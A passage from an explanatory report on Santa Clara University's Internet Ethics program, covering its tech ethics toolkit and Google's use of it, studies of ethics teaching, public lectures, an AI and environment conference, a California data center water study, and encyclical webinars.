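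People using *remembering the ethical benefits of creative work* ask whether customers will really be better off with the product and what the team is willing to sacrifice to do it right. *Think about the terrible people* starts from a remark Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made in 2017 about why the internet keeps needing repairs: "it didn't occur to us that there were criminals." In the example, designers of a tracking device for children's collars realize that careless parents might use it as a babysitter, predators could use it to look for unattended children, and anyone could hide it in a partner's clothing. They shelve the product until they can restrict its use. This is the only one of the seven examples in which using a tool stops a project.

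The last tool, *closing the loop*, applies after a product's release. The company sets up channels for reports of the product's ethical effects and decides who has to act on them. Vallor warns that high user engagement is not a measure of ethical success. In her example, local organizations report that people are using a product to organize violence against an ethnic minority, and a vice president has the relevant function suspended in that region.

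Vallor, Green and Raicu (2018), in *Ethics in Tech Practice*, a sample workflow, place the tools in a conventional design process with nine stages:

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Idea | Case-based analysis |
| Sketch | Expanding the circle |
| Feasibility assessment | Risk sweeping; pre-mortem |
| Prototype | Ethical benefits; expanding the circle |
| Interface design | Expanding the circle; terrible people |
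| Development | Terrible people; ethical benefits |
| Testing | Expanding the circle; pre-mortem |
| Release | Closing the loop; terrible people |
| Feedback | Expanding the circle; closing the loop |

They present this as a quick sketch that each organization has to adapt. Risk sweeping appears once, compared with four times in the health device example, while expanding the circle appears at five stages. A team that followed the whole chart would do 16 exercises for each product. Some are just a question or two, but a small company would probably have to choose among them.

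### Use at X and Google

Some of the materials had a trial run in a workshop at X (formerly Google X), a research company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Omidyar Network's announcement does not give the number of participants or the results.

In a December 2018 post, Google reported that more than 100 employees in different countries had tried training based on *Ethics in Technology Practice*, with extra material on the AI Principles it had published that June. It also reported that more than 21,000 employees had taken a separate technical course on machine learning, to which it had added a module on fairness.

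The ethics course was called "Tech Ethics in Practice." According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), about 200 employees had taken it in person, including more than 50 senior leaders. The version for leaders covered incentives, performance metrics and the resources teams need. Google was also producing a video version, which it hoped thousands of employees would take by the end of 2019. In July 2020 Google said just over 800 employees had taken the training, so it seems to have missed that target.

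Later reports give much larger numbers, but for other training. For example, the figure of more than 10,000 in Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) is for a separate course on the AI Principles and the company's internal procedures. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the ethics course as foundational. Google cut the self-study version from four parts to one after feedback from employees, according to *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022). Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that completions were rising by 23 percent a quarter that year, but gives no total. The staff training section of Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) covers boot camps, workshops and a game, and does not mention the course. Google may have retired it or merged it into something else.

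Google later changed its AI Principles, which since 2018 had listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) presented new Principles centered on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, without the list. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the revision reflects the company's latest understanding of the opportunities and risks. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* traces the original Principles to employee protests over Project Maven, which used AI for military drone surveillance, and treats the reversal as a signal to employees that value-driven work is unwelcome.

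Nothing suggests that the revision is connected to what happened to the course, which was already missing from the staff training section in 2023. But the course could only teach engineers to ask who might misuse a product. The company's leaders had to decide which products to rule out.

### Does this kind of teaching work?

The numbers from Santa Clara and Google count people who requested or attended something. They do not measure what anyone learned or whether anyone designed a product differently as a result.

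The best available evidence comes from other curricula. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) surveyed students about modules that Northeastern University places inside its computing courses, much as Santa Clara intends its own modules to be used. They found a positive effect on moral attitudes, and students left believing they were better prepared for the ethical side of their future careers. Kopec and colleagues note, however, that the popularity of such modules has outpaced the evidence for them. A Mozilla Foundation grant supported the study.

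These results are encouraging, but students who feel prepared may not be, and a short course could even make people overconfident. A second study, by Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), has a similar limitation. According to *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, they asked computer science undergraduates whether ethics modules had met goals such as connecting ethics to the course content and making it safe to share opinions. Students can judge whether they felt safe more reliably than they can predict whether they will notice an ethical problem at work five years later.

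Google comes closer to reporting a change in behavior, though for a different program, its two-day Moral Imagination workshop. By 2022, 248 employees from 23 teams had taken it, and the company says this led to deeper and continuing consultations on AI ethics. But teams that agree to spend two days on ethics might have asked for advice anyway.

Researchers could test the Santa Clara materials more fairly by building on Vallor's comparison with birdwatching. Some months after the training, they could give trained and untrained students an ordinary design task, without mentioning ethics, and count the ethical problems each group noticed.

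### Training and reputation

The materials give some support to the common suspicion that company ethics training mainly improves the company's image. Vallor and colleagues tell companies that ethical reputation is becoming the standard by which people judge them and helps them attract and keep talented staff. Several of the toolkit's examples focus on damage to a brand, and in one, a planned response saves a product from "a PR disaster."

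Yet the same authors say that training has limits. Without the right incentives, channels of communication and resources, they write, good intentions "won't make much of a difference" to a company's products. They also want leaders at every level to notice and reward ethical work. In the toolkit, Vallor says that even a company with a values statement, a chief ethics officer and compulsory ethics training for new staff is relying on little more than "ethics vaporware" if it does nothing to build ethics into its procedures and incentives.

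This is a strong answer to the charge against the authors, who plainly do not think a workshop is enough, but a weaker one for the companies that use their materials. A company can use the free materials to run a workshop, announce it and leave its bonuses and deadlines as they were. Google did more. Its course for leaders covered incentives, and by December 2018 it had carried out more than 100 reviews of AI projects and deals and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition product. It is harder to tell from outside whether managers changed how they rewarded their teams.

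A company that fears a scandal may run honest risk sweeps, but that fear gives it little reason to look for harms that never become public, such as a data sale that the people affected never hear about. Vallor says one reason teams overlook ethical risks is that they mistake them for PR risks. A company that adopts the toolkit to protect its image has a motive to make that mistake.

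## What happens at the program's public events, and whom do they reach?

The program's company workshops are private, but it also holds public events. The longest-running are in the "IT, Ethics, and Law" series, which the Center runs with the university's High Tech Law Institute, now the Datta Center for High Tech Law. The series is about whether ethics and law can keep up with new technologies, a concern much like the one Raicu encountered when she started her job.

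The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *IT, Ethics, and Law Lecture Series* is older than the Internet Ethics program. The series page lists 43 events, starting with a November 2005 panel on video games. The panelists included Leland Yee, a California assemblyman who had written a measure against selling violent games to minors, and a computer engineering student who played video games. By 2019, Raicu was managing the series with the law institute's staff.

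Some events feature a single guest. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society, gave a talk called "Minds for Sale" in October 2009. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified ads site craigslist, came for a conversation in January 2012. In March 2019 Kara Swisher, then a New York Times technology columnist, gave a talk on Silicon Valley and ethics subtitled "Prognosis for a Sick Patient."

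Other events are panels that combine disciplines. In December 2022 Raicu moderated one on rules that require internet services to determine their users' ages. Eric Goldman, a law professor, and Sara Krehbiel, a computer scientist, discussed whether such rules would make children safer and what the drawbacks would be. A service has to check adults as well to identify the children, so deciding what the law should require depends on what the technology would reveal about every user. In May 2023 Raicu moderated a panel on generative AI and artists, which covered how developers collect training data, whether their copying counts as fair use, and what happens to creative work.

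The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Events* page describes the series as biannual, and the total number of events over two decades fits that rate. But there has been only one event a year since 2023, and the speakers have become more local. Only three of the eight events since 2021 list a speaker from outside the university: Scott Shipman of the blockchain company Dapper Labs, the attorney Brittan Heller, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, whom Raicu interviewed in February 2026.

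### The 2024 conference

Raicu's largest event was "AI and the Environment: Sustaining the Common Good," a daylong conference on November 1, 2024. She led the organizing, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cosponsored it with Next 10, a California nonprofit that works on the economy and the environment. Admission was free, and the Center streamed the day live, according to its announcement, *AI and the Environment* (2024).

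The six panels covered AI's environmental footprint, AI and water, "greening" AI, AI for sustainability, the implications for business, and regulation and environmental law. The speakers included Emma Strubell and Shaolei Ren, whose research helped draw attention to AI's energy and water use. Benjamin Lee, Konstantin Klemmer, Joseph Keller, and faculty and staff from eight Santa Clara departments also spoke. On the law panel, Raicu joined Betsy Popken, who directs the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, and Tseming Yang, a Santa Clara law professor.

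In *Recordings of Presentations from "AI and the Environment"*, Raicu (2024) draws a single conclusion, that incentives won't change as long as people promote AI's benefits while its downsides stay hidden. She doesn't go through the panels one by one, so anyone who wants the arguments in detail has to watch about six hours of video.

One panel on the agenda treated AI as a tool for protecting the environment, while others treated it as a burden. Both can be true, since AI can improve climate models and still use water that a town needs. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' annual report, in *AI and the Environment*, therefore calls for attention to how the benefits and burdens are distributed, as well as how they balance.

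### Data centers and water

After the conference, Next 10 gave Raicu and Iris Stewart-Frey, who directs the university's Water and Climate Justice Lab, $50,000 to study data centers and water in California. Data centers use water to cool their servers, and power plants use more to generate the centers' electricity. *The Intersection of Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice* (Stewart-Frey, Guingona and colleagues, 2026), published that May with the study's results, maps the state's known operating and planned data centers. Raicu and several students are co-authors.

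For the vast majority of sites, the researchers found no public environmental planning documents and no information about the cooling system or the type of water used. In Los Angeles County, they found no planning documents for about 93 percent of data centers, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *New Report Studies Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice*. Some developers appear to avoid a full review through ministerial approval, in which officials check only that a project meets fixed requirements.

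Without figures for each site, Stewart-Frey and colleagues scored the places instead. They rated five case study locations from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most socially vulnerable or the most short of water:

| Location | Social vulnerability | Water scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Gilroy (planned) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Sacramento | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Imperial County (planned) | 3.8 | 5.0 |

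Early data centers clustered in urban technology hubs, but companies are increasingly building or proposing the largest new ones in places with higher scores. Gilroy depends on a closed groundwater basin and has no backup source. Imperial County gets all its water from the Colorado River, which is already subject to mandatory cuts.

The scores measure how exposed a place is, not how much damage a data center does there. A high score means the neighbors have little protection if a facility uses a lot of water, but outsiders often can't find out how much it uses. The findings therefore support the recommendation that lawmakers require standardized disclosure better than they support any estimate of harm. An appendix also applies all six ethical lenses to the choice of sites, the kind of analysis that Raicu's case studies leave to readers.

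In *When Data Scarcity, Water Scarcity, and Data Center Development Meet* (June 2026), Raicu addresses the public argument over data centers. By one count, local opposition has blocked more than 75 projects. She writes that people often dismiss the opponents as uninformed, but that the organizations with the best information have only recently begun to release it, and that total figures can hide a serious effect on one community. She warns that when information and water are both scarce, oversimplifying is likely to lead to worse outcomes for both opponents and supporters. She also told The Desert Review, "We do need data centers."

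Andy Masley, a writer who checks claims about AI's resource use, presents the other side on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He argues that data centers don't use an especially large amount of resources and that a bestselling book overestimated AI's water use a thousandfold. The book's error is a good example of what Raicu warns against, but missing data probably can't excuse a mistake that large, since Masley caught it. His broader argument is compatible with hers, because the industry could use a modest amount of water overall while one facility strains a small water district.

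Next 10 cosponsored the conference, funded and published the study, and hosted a webinar on it with the university on June 11, 2026. Stewart-Frey and colleagues acknowledge that Next 10's perspective significantly shaped the direction and depth of their research. Next 10 is nonpartisan and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem, but funding from a second source would make the findings harder for developers to dismiss.

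### Other events in 2025 and 2026

Raicu often takes part in events that other parts of the university run, and she announces some of them on her blog, so it is easy to credit her program with too much. In February 2025 she was master of ceremonies at an AI summit that the Markkula family hosted with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and Finland's Aalto University. She also led its panel, which included the chief architect of Hewlett Packard Labs, according to Santa Clara University's *Markkula Family Hosts Summit on Future of AI and Humanity*. That May she was a panelist at Digital Dignity Day. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at the Center, moderated.

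In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu invited people to an online event on November 7, 2025, about chatbot users who lose touch with reality. The guest was Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Eleven days later, Brian Green of the Technology Ethics program moderated a panel on autonomous weapons. The panelists were a social scientist, a former Navy officer and a professor of military science (Raicu, 2026, *Ethics in The Age of Autonomous Weapons*). They discussed who is accountable when machines make life-or-death decisions and how much human oversight such weapons need.

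The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics listed an item on "the ethics of integrating AI (amid claims of widespread adoption)" under "Upcoming Events" on the program's page, but it was a blog post, Raicu's *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"* (August 2025). In it, she objects that companies add generative AI to familiar products, often without clear explanations or an easy way to turn it off. According to Google's help page, for instance, users could not turn off AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, although they could apply a filter afterwards. This is a good reason to be cautious about adoption figures, since people who can't decline a feature are counted as users.

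The Center as a whole organized four webinars in the summer of 2026 on *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) that Pope Leo XIV issued in May. Santa Clara University's *Ethics Center to Host AI and 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) gives the program:

| Date | Topic | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Education | Irina Raicu, David DeCosse, Ann Skeet |
| July 22 | Labor | Irina Raicu, Davina Hurt, Matthew Carnes |
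| July 29 | Consciousness | Brian Green, Bill O'Neill, Erick Ramirez |
| August 5 | "Disarming AI" | David DeCosse, Bill O'Neill, Ann Skeet |

"Disarming" seems to mean more than giving up weapons. According to *Are We Building Babel or Jerusalem?*, Santa Clara University's account of an earlier campus panel, Leo contrasts a Tower of Babel, where power is concentrated and the vulnerable suffer, with a rebuilt Jerusalem based on cooperation and shared dignity.

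The consciousness webinar dealt with the most disputed part of the encyclical. Leo writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence, have no experiences and do not understand what they produce. Raicu reports in *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?* (August 2026) that Leo has been criticized for not engaging with the arguments for the opposite view. The panelists also mostly left those arguments aside and discussed AI's effect on human consciousness, though Ramirez briefly summarized them near the end.

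Raicu made up for some of this by linking to articles on both sides. She also quotes an author whose survey found that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, were 84 percent men and mostly under 30. She expects the encyclical to bring more varied voices into the debate. It may well, but that doesn't answer the critics, who want Leo to reply to particular arguments.

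### Workshops for practitioners

Raicu also teaches the method in person. In November 2019 she led a session at a technology policy workshop run by the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics. She began with the comparison between ethical issues and birds and introduced the Framework. The attendees then applied its lenses together to a case about facial recognition research. Two months later she published *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, which has the same title as the session.

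That March she and Green, both of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, had given a more basic talk at Strata, a data industry conference in San Francisco. They had 25 minutes to explain what ethics is and what data ethics means. The San Francisco workshop was probably more useful to people who work with data, because they had to apply the lenses to a difficult case instead of only hearing about them.

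### The AI Ethics Literacy collection

People who miss the events can find many of the recordings in the *Guide to AI Ethics Literacy* (July 2025), which Raicu and Vincent curated. The guide defines AI ethics literacy as the part of AI literacy that covers the ethical issues in developing and using generative AI. It is intended for developers, students, teachers and parents, among others.

It covers 19 issues, including familiar ones such as bias, privacy, copyright and labor. It also covers some that get less attention, such as the effects of AI on the human spirit and "moral deskilling," the worry that people who hand over moral decisions will lose the ability to make them. Each issue has articles, case studies and videos from the Center's website. The environmental section includes all six panels from the 2024 conference.

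A teacher planning a class on companion chatbots, for example, could start with the heading "Social Life (with Chatbots)." The class could read an essay on whether chatbot friendships make people happy, then apply the lenses to *Chatbots and Agency*. Raicu and Vincent warn that the readings describe the technology at one moment and that people need to redo the analysis as it changes, so the teacher should also check what chatbots do now.

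The collection has no readings yet on three of its issues: socio-economic inequality, AI slop (low-quality generated content), and superintelligence. The only item filed under consciousness, *Chatbots and Agency*, is mainly about a company's choices, so Raicu's later post is a better guide to the consciousness debate. The curators admit that the collection leans toward caution and say this is a response to the hype. That is reasonable for readers who have already heard the hype, but a class would need outside readings to get a strong case for using AI.

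### Who takes part, and who gets challenged?

Senior company representatives have spoken in the lecture series, but often alone. LinkedIn's general counsel spoke in 2009, Twitter's in 2010, and Twitter's head of trust and safety in 2019, and the list of events names no other speaker for those dates. Critics such as Swisher and Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter who spoke about sentencing algorithms in 2016, appeared at separate events. Regular attendees would have heard both sides, but seldom in reply to each other. One exception was a 2014 panel on ethical hacking with a security director from Tesla and a technologist from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

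The best-documented challenge came at another organization's event. On March 24, 2025, Raicu appeared with Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, at a San Francisco public forum announced in Commonwealth Club World Affairs' *Are We Smart Enough to Curb AI's Environmental Impacts?* (2025). Raicu's answer to the title question was partly that "we" are smart enough but not yet committed enough, which is a mild rebuke because "we" could be anyone. She had been more specific in an October op-ed for The Mercury News, where she called for disclosure of each data center's cooling system, water consumption and water sources. That request is specific enough that people would notice if a company agreed with it in general terms and then did nothing.

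Disagreement was less likely at the encyclical webinars because all the panelists worked for the university. Even the labor panel included no one from a union or an employer.

The Center has published no attendance or viewing figures for the lecture series, the conference or the webinars. The closest thing to audience data is the Strata talk's average rating of five stars, from three people. The 2024 conference was meant for academics, industry, government, students and the public, but it ran from nine to five on a Friday, when many people can't leave work. The livestream and recordings should have helped those people follow it, and the webinars' lunchtime slot should have made them easier to attend. People had to register for the conference and the webinars, so the Center probably has numbers it could publish.
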